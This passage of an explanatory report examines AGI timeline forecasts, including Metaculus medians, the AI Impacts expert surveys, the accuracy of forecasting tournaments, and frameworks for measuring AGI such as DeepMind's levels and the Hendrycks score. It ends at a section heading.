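In early 2020 the median forecast for weak AGI was around 2051. By the time of The Decoder's article it was January 2026, and when the Manifold market on weak AGI opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. Both dates passed with the question still open. That does not refute the forecasts, since a median puts half the probability on later dates.

The table shows the median forecasts since then and how far in the future each one was at the time. The March 2026 figure for general AI comes from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

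| When | Weak AGI | Years ahead | General AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around New Year 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 1.9 | – | – |
| 22 Feb 2025 | – | – | 4 Apr 2030 | 5.1 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1.8 | – | – |
| 13 Oct 2025 | 15 Aug 2027 | 1.8 | Oct 2033 | 8.0 |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | 2.0 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
| March 2026 | Apr 2028 | 2.1 | Sept 2032 | 6.5 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 2.0 | Feb 2033 | 6.7 |
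| 26 Oct 2026 | 3 Sept 2027 | 0.9 | 8 Nov 2030 | 4.0 |

The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* moved eighteen months later, from December 2026 to June 2028. About eighteen months passed between the two forecasts, so weak AGI stayed roughly two years away throughout, although the dates alone suggest that forecasters grew steadily more pessimistic.

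Forecasters who learned nothing new would produce the same pattern. Suppose they give the question the same chance h of resolving in any month. The chance that it is still open after t months is (1 − h)^t, and the median is the t at which this equals one half. A median of 24 months means h = 1 − 0.5^(1/24), or about 3% a month. If nothing happens for six months and h stays the same, the median is still 24 months ahead, so the predicted date has moved six months later. However, the change between June and October 2026, from two years ahead to less than one, is a real revision.

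The median forecast on the general question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), moved differently, going from about five years ahead in February 2025 to eight years ahead in October. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, an episode of the careers charity 80,000 Hours' podcast, gives a median of July 2031 for the start of 2025, which is later than the February figure, and November 2033 for about a year afterwards. The change is large from either starting figure.

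Rob Wiblin, who presents the podcast, offered an explanation. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, had raised hopes in late 2024 that training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, would carry over to messier work. During 2025 it became clear that models good at proofs and code still couldn't organise an event. Much of their improvement also seemed to come from longer thinking time, which companies could not keep multiplying without far more chips. Wiblin said he was not very confident in this explanation. In the July 2026 sequel, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he withdrew much of the point about thinking time after a new analysis found that AI's cost relative to a person's had stayed at about 3%.

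By then opinion had shifted again, towards earlier dates. In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had convinced many programmers that they could leave a whole project to an AI agent, and AI companies' revenue was growing faster than almost anyone had expected. Wiblin moved his own expected date for AGI about a year earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which follows named forecasters, found that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier. Yet the median on Metaculus's weak AGI question kept moving later until June. The question's rules may account for part of the difference, because they call for a Loebner-type test, and agents that can build apps don't make anyone more likely to run one.

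These explanations concern the general mood, and Metaculus forecasters may have had other reasons. The site lets users list and vote on "key factors", but the votes seem a poor guide to those reasons. In October 2025, the most popular factor for the weak question was a Chinese war with Taiwan, with 27 votes. AI agents reliably completing chains of more than 50 steps, a serious suggestion, had one vote, while an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna had 22.

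The most recent shift in the forecasts was the sharpest. According to a reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, the median forecast for general AGI was February 2033 on 4 September 2026. By late October it was November 2030. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between those dates, which is the obvious explanation, though the forecasters gave no reason for the change. In October they also put a quarter of the probability for weak AGI before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some of those forecasts are probably out of date, but others may come from people who think that a released system already qualifies and nobody has shown it yet.

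### From weak AGI to superintelligence

Metaculus also asks forecasters how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The median was 32.8 months in October 2025 and 28.1 a year later. The later forecast is very uncertain, with its middle half running from about eight months to almost ten years. It also comes from only 357 people, compared with about 1,800 for the question about when weak AGI will arrive.

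The median date for weak AGI is September 2027. Adding the 28 months forecast between weak AGI and superintelligence gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. The sum is rough, because medians do not add exactly and a long tail of late dates would push the true figure later. Going by the questions' titles, the three forecasts seem to put superintelligence before general intelligence. The rules allow this order, since a system could far exceed the best scientists and still lack the robotic dexterity to assemble a model Ferrari, which the general AI question requires.

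The measured gap also depends on when the weak AGI question resolves. If the Atari game delayed that by a year while models kept improving, the gap would shrink by a year even though superintelligence came no sooner.

### The title and the rules

The Decoder reported in a headline that Metaculus predicted "human-like AI by 2026", although a system could meet all the weak conditions and still be very bad at most of what people do. The commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog took the general median as a late estimate for AGI, "presumably including a supercoder" and AI that improves itself, but neither is in the question's rules. Forecasters can make the same mistake, and nobody knows how many follow the rules and how many forecast their own idea of AGI. If some do each, the median mixes answers to two different questions.

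The rules could be too lenient or too strict. Every task on the general list except the model car takes a few hours at most, so a system might pass without being able to keep a project going for a month. A system that could do all office work might also fail because of the car. Informed readers disagree about which error is more likely. In a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the question will not seem general enough to count as AGI. Matuschak, by contrast, thought the criteria described a weak superintelligence.

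Each question also depends on its slowest condition, because it can't resolve until AI has met all four. Suppose each condition has a 90% chance of being within reach by the end of 2028. If the four are independent, the chance of all of them is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the fourth has only a 30% chance, the chance of all four can't exceed 30%. The median may therefore be a forecast of progress on one video game or in robotic manipulation, rather than of general ability.

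Somebody also has to run the test. If a capable system has a 90% chance of existing by some date, but there is only a 60% chance that anyone will have run the necessary tests on it, the chance of a demonstration is 54%. A laboratory gains little from showing in 2026 that its model can handle Winograd schemas. The Turing conditions also require a model that will pose as human. A trader on Manifold sold a stake in a similar market after realising that somebody would have to bother making the test and would need a leading model willing to do this. Developers train their models to admit to being AI and to refuse dangerous requests, so a judge could expose one by asking for a chemical weapon recipe. The general question can resolve through a developer's statement instead of a test, but the developer would still have to claim that its model could pass one.

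The opposite danger is that a company might train a model specifically for the listed tasks, such as playing Montezuma's Revenge, to gain publicity. The weak question's limits on SAT papers and hours of play show that its author anticipated this, but they do not stop a model from reading a walkthrough of all 24 rooms.

### Why fixed rules are still worth having

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anybody will mark a prediction of AGI that doesn't define it. The prediction, which reads simply "AGI 2027", was the last of nine made in October 2026 by the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report makes predictions each autumn and marks them a year later. The marking is fairly strict, since a prediction with several conditions counts as right only if all of them came true. The previous year's predictions were marked as two hits, five partial hits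 and three misses.

By comparison, the faults in the Metaculus questions are at least visible. A reader who thinks the Atari game is irrelevant can discount the forecast accordingly. The conditions also stayed in place while AI systems changed, so forecasts from 2020 and 2026 are about roughly the same thing. This matters because people often revise their idea of intelligence after a machine succeeds. When the weak question resolves, the date can be compared with every forecast since January 2020.

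A question can be made easier to resolve, but usually by forecasting something less interesting. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release. The question resolved "No" without anyone having to test the model, but it measured only what OpenAI chose to announce.

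## Surveys of AI experts and how accurate their forecasts were

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so its medians don't show what AI researchers in general expect. Finding that out requires surveying many researchers, including those who have never volunteered an opinion. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has published three such surveys, led by Katja Grace, with nearly the same questions each time.

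### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016 Grace's team surveyed researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted replied (21%). A second survey, in 2022, had 738 respondents. For the third, in October 2023, the team added researchers from three more conferences and a journal, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the response rate as 15%. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views about AI would be no more likely to reply than others.

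The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group answered a question about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents to both questions were told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

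Each respondent gave three dates, each with a probability that the event would happen by then. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year when the average reaches 50%. This is not the median respondent's answer, and people who expect the event very late or never strongly influence it. If 30 of 100 respondents give the event almost no chance by any date, the other 70 must give it an average probability of about 71% before the overall average reaches 50%.

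| Survey | Machine intelligence, 10% chance | Machine intelligence, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The date by which respondents gave machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the next sixteen months or so, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. The wider sample doesn't explain the change, because respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the rest. The date for full automation moved more, first 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. Only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so some of the movement is probably noise.

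There has been at least one more round of the survey, in 2024. Grace wrote in July 2025 that its results "should be out soon", in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). In January 2026 the AI Impacts blog listed a reanalysis of the 2023 answers but nothing from the 2024 round.

### Why two similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. Respondents in 2023 put full automation 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, and the gap was even larger in the earlier surveys. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves. But the survey software assigned the questions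 at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they point out several differences between the questions. Only the question about machine intelligence told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption probably doesn't explain the 69-year gap, unless researchers think a catastrophe is fairly likely. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last. Someone who has just thought of such a job is likely to give a later date for all jobs. "Occupation" may also suggest physical work more strongly than "task" does, and some people may have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to.

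Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and the sciences (77) as the last to be automated. AI researchers know the difficulties of their own work better than those of a surgeon's work, which may have affected their answers.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the study under the same title in October 2025. It adds a third estimate, based on how far respondents said their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years respondents gave for machine intelligence and far below the 93 they gave for full automation, although reaching human level in one area is an easier milestone than either.

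How people state their answer can move the forecast date by more than a decade. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents gave the year by which the chance of machine intelligence would reach 50%, and their answers put it 17 years away. The other half gave the chance for fixed numbers of years ahead, and their answers put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which method is more accurate. All the surveys used both, so the change between 2022 and 2023 is more trustworthy than either date. Even the longer 2023 estimate was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

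### Is AGI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI is about 20 years away. They reduced 95 predictions published since 1950 to the year in which each author expected human-level AI. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed clustered at about the same distance. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

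That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error, which AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains and both authors accept. The column they had read as identifying experts recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by occupation. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of the predicted dates were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else.

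The joke is therefore roughly right about AGI researchers and futurists but much less so about the rest of the field. People who publish a date may also be more optimistic than their colleagues. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit the joke either, because the forecast time until machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to about 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

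Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected the theory because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

Their most useful argument, which doesn't depend on the spreadsheet, is that experts tend to judge well when they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts the arrival of AGI gets that feedback. People who forecast next year's test scores do get it.

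### Forecasting contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest to forecast the best AI scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition problems that his own group had assembled, and another was MMLU, a question set that is part of Metaculus's conditions for general AI. Professional forecasters on the site Hypermind competed for $5,000 a question.

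*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares forecasts for June 2022 with the actual results. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasts were made. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The year before, Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected MATH to pass 50% as early as 2025.

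The forecasters had some excuses. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, so a day's delay would have made their forecast look much better. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a respected group, to forecast the 2026 score without that limit, and 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, which was for four years later.

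Forecasts for the next year were more accurate. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the June 2023 results fell comfortably inside the ranges Steinhardt himself had forecast. MATH reached 69.6%, slightly lower than he expected, and MMLU was slightly higher than he expected. He ranked the Metaculus forecasters about level with himself, followed by AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting all kinds of events) and, last, Hypermind's forecasters. The AI experts and superforecasters came from a larger tournament.

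The Forecasting Research Institute ran that tournament in 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions about risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The largest surprise was in mathematics, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary school students. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

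A Brier score measures how bad such a miss is. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For the Olympiad question,

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.977² ≈ 0.955

experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.914² ≈ 0.835

These are terrible scores, but a score on one question is weak evidence about a forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 of them should happen. If one of 43 such events did happen, the forecaster's average score would be about 0.023, which is excellent.

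The same forecasters also underestimated AI performance on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. Across these and the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Better language models could have caused all four misses, so they are not independent, but together they are stronger evidence of a bias than the Olympiad alone.

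Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extends the current trend. People with better short-term records didn't hold noticeably different views about long-term risks, so the results to date are little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to believe.

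### What came early and what came late

Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts for the 32 narrower milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech. He judged that AI had publicly reached ten of them by February 2023, while the surveyed researchers' probabilities had implied about nine. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long or to come 1.5 times sooner. Levermore concluded that they had forecast fairly well.

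That seems a little generous. Someone who gave every milestone a 28% chance, and so expected nine in total, would have scored about 0.22. The researchers were roughly right about the overall pace, but their knowledge of individual tasks barely improved their score. But Levermore's method was somewhat unfair to them, because he rounded their probabilities down when a date fell between two of their answers.

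AI mastered text and programming tasks sooner than the researchers expected. For example, they gave AI an even chance of writing good simple Python programs by 2026, and Levermore judged that it could do so by early 2023. Progress in robotics and games was slower than they expected. They forecast robots that could fold laundry as well as people within about five and a half years, and a program that could beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds within four. Neither had publicly appeared by 2023. However, the survey asked what a leading laboratory could do if it tried, and laboratories may not have tried very hard at Angry Birds.

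Progress in automated driving also seems to have disappointed researchers. In 2022 and 2023 they gave later dates than in 2016 for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, according to Grace and colleagues' peer-reviewed study. The date moved earlier only for AI researchers, the fourth job on the list. In Steinhardt's contest, progress was also slower than forecast on one test, which measures whether image classifiers can withstand tiny changes designed to fool them.

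AI has progressed in mathematics much faster than experts expected. The 2023 respondents forecast that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2050. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and a proof made with AI appeared in November 2026. The survey required a solution without further human input, so the proof may not meet its exact wording, but the forecast was clearly too late. Even people who follow the field closely have been surprised. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year, and by early March the figure already looked too low.

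Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress, too. The tournament's participants expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

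| Measure, end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

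Most respondents worked or studied in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Those who expected it later answered these questions about as accurately as those who expected it sooner. People can agree about next year's benchmark results and still disagree about AGI, because some think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it.

### The forecasts of 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel when a very demanding form of AGI would arrive. The system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

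Those dates assume that the event happens this century, which the median panellist thought 80% likely. An overall chance of 50% therefore requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts gave conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% in roughly the late 2050s. The panel was forecasting when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after a system first qualifies.

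Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the term AGI, has long forecast a much earlier date. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong he gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI has to match what people can typically do, not what strong professionals do in every job. Legg and the panel could therefore both be right if his milestone arrives in 2027 and theirs in 2050.

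Small changes in a definition can greatly change forecasts, even when the same people answer. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected that in 25 years AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and that in 50 years it would be able to do 99%.

Sometimes it is unclear which definition forecasters had in mind. According to Epoch AI, the AI Digest's question about machine intelligence seems to have included robotics, but the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes it as covering only cognitive tasks. Both give a median date of 2030.

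Other people disagree about the dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Patel's milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's, except that it has no limit on cost. Yet the panel's experts gave theirs only a 25% chance of being reached by 2039, even assuming it is reached this century. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the panel answered months before the autumn's mathematical results.

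Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued for later dates, had seen those results. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Comparing that date with Patel's 2030 mixes the two kinds of disagreement, since full automation may require robots as well as expertise. The 20% estimate comes closer to isolating their disagreement about dates.

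Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compared the company's staff with the public. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they seem to disagree mostly about how fast it will improve. Staff know more about the technology, but people who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job at an AI company.

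One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which avoided the problem of defining AGI by leaving the judgement to him. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

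## Comparing AI with people, ability by ability

Leaving the verdict to one philosopher avoids having to define AGI, but nobody else can check the answer. Another approach is to list the abilities that make up general intelligence, measure how well people do at each one, and see which of these abilities a machine can match. Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this is hard because AGI is about generality, and it is much easier to build a test for one specific thing. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, and a group of 33 authors led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety have tried to solve this problem by dividing general ability into parts small enough to test.

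Both groups have to deal with the jagged profiles of current systems, which are strong in some abilities and weak in others. A single score for such a system depends heavily on how the scorer combines the results for each ability.

### DeepMind's levels

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues rated AI systems on performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The table shows their grid with some of their examples.

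| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
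| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level by performing at that standard on most non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

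In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots Competent at writing short essays and simple programs but lower at most other tasks, including mathematics, which made them Emerging AGI overall. A 2025 revision renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 ratings, so the ratings don't show how well the systems of 2026 perform.

People can agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, and the grid helps separate these two kinds of dispute. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI because they could do so many things. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial, but they class such models as Emerging because their answers were not reliably correct. They think Competent AGI comes closest to many definitions of AGI, but that OpenAI's economic definition fits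 Exceptional AGI better.

Placing a system on the grid is hard, even with exact percentiles. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. By their own rule, they should have compared it with people who have the skill, and the 90th percentile of illustrators is a far higher standard than that of the general population. The rule also makes the general column very demanding. A median programmer is rarely also a median translator and accountant, so hardly any individual would rate as Competent on a list with many specialist tasks.

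Morris and colleagues did not propose such a list. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can write down everything a general intelligence might do. They also did not set the share of tasks a system must pass, but said it would be very high and probably below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too.

### Minimal AGI and the search for failures

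Legg, who co-wrote the levels paper, later described a scale with fewer steps. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Superintelligence goes beyond full AGI.

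In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus accused Legg of subtly redefining AGI and moving the goalposts. Legg had defined it as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that humans can typically do. The charge seems weak, because Morris and colleagues attribute much the same wording to Legg and Goertzel's early use of the term. But Marcus's own definition includes reliability comparable to a person's, which Legg's doesn't mention. A system could beat the typical human score on a task and still occasionally fail in ways that hardly any person would.

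Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. The system first takes a broad set of tests covering things people typically do. If it passes them all, teams of people spend months looking for a weak point, with access to every detail of the system. If they find none, Legg would accept that it is AGI.

Developers can train for any fixed list, which is its main weakness, and the search makes up for this. Like Turing's interrogator, the teams choose their questions after the developers have finished, but they have months instead of minutes, and the machine doesn't have to pretend to be human. Nobody has to agree on how to add up abilities either, because the system fails if there is a single ordinary task it cannot do.

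People would also fail this test, though, if it were taken literally. If the teams assembled 1,000 tasks, each of which 95% of adults can do, the average adult would fail 50 of them. Morris and colleagues respond, for their own benchmark, that the remaining failures may be so specialised or atypical that they make no practical difference, but somebody still has to judge which failures those are. As a safeguard, the same teams could spend some time searching for failures in a few human volunteers, to see how many an ordinary person has.

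In September 2026 DeepMind's leaders did not think any system had reached this point. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the launch essay for their new publication defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The essay said that current systems still failed at some basic tasks, though its authors expected the gaps to close soon. Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI.

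### The Cognitive Framework

Applying the levels requires a list of abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), written for Google DeepMind, provides one by dividing general intelligence into ten faculties, drawn from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

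Each faculty consists of smaller abilities. Memory, for example, includes remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk while at the shop. It also includes forgetting, because a system that never discards outdated information will have trouble finding what it needs.

Testers give a system a wide range of tasks, give the same tasks to people, and work out where the system falls within the human range for each ability. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, come in several formats, and range from easy to very hard for people. They should also stay private, to keep them out of training data, and an outside party should audit the tasks and the results.

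The human baseline comes from a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school diploma. They get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system. This baseline is usually easier to beat than the one in the levels paper, which uses skilled adults. In a test of legal knowledge, for example, the system is compared with the general public rather than with people who know the law.

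If 1,000 people take the tests and a system outscores 930 of them on reasoning but only 120 on learning, its profile puts it at the 93rd percentile for reasoning and the 12th for learning. Burnell and colleagues would expect such a system to struggle in at least some real situations despite its high reasoning score, and a system above the median in all ten faculties to do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample at everything, but they would still want further scrutiny because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

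Few people are above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2^10) would be. But people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to one in eleven. A system with this profile would then be better rounded than about nine people in ten. That is a reasonable standard for a machine meant to do anything a person can, but most people don't meet it, so it would be too strict as a criterion for AGI.

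Burnell and colleagues scored no real systems, and the three profiles they published are hypothetical. They judged the existing tests inadequate, with large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better tests were also public, so models might have trained on them, and the team was working with academics to build private ones. They acknowledged that researchers still had to show how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work.

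### The Hendrycks score

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues scored real systems. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Their co-authors include Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory they use.

That theory is Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It summarises about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits also tend to be good at reversing them, but don't have better vocabularies than other people, the digit tests probably draw on one ability and the vocabulary test on another. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as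 reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones, such as scanning a picture for a detail, at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals follow it.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each a weight of 10%, for a total score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
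| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to understanding long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
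| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, meaning they could retain almost nothing from recent experience. The tests include tasks such as summarising the end of a novel draft the user shared the day before, recalling a grocery list, or applying a new balance-sheet format agreed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to amnesia. A model that has to be given the same background again each day is much less useful than its knowledge suggests.

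Ten of the thirty points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all. Another seven came from reasoning and six from mathematics. The scores for speed and for both kinds of long-term memory did not change. On retrieval, both models scored zero out of four for not making things up. One question that tests this asks for Napoleon's key strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

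A model can score zero in the table and still have some of an ability. GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning, although Bubeck and colleagues had seen an early version of it work out how to rest a laptop on nine eggs. The scoring is coarse, with only one point for planning and two for deduction, and a model has to do fairly well to earn any of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but leave people to score a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. They accept that graders may reach different totals. In October 2025 they wrote that a system was unlikely to reach 100% within a year. In August 2026 their website for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

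### What an average hides

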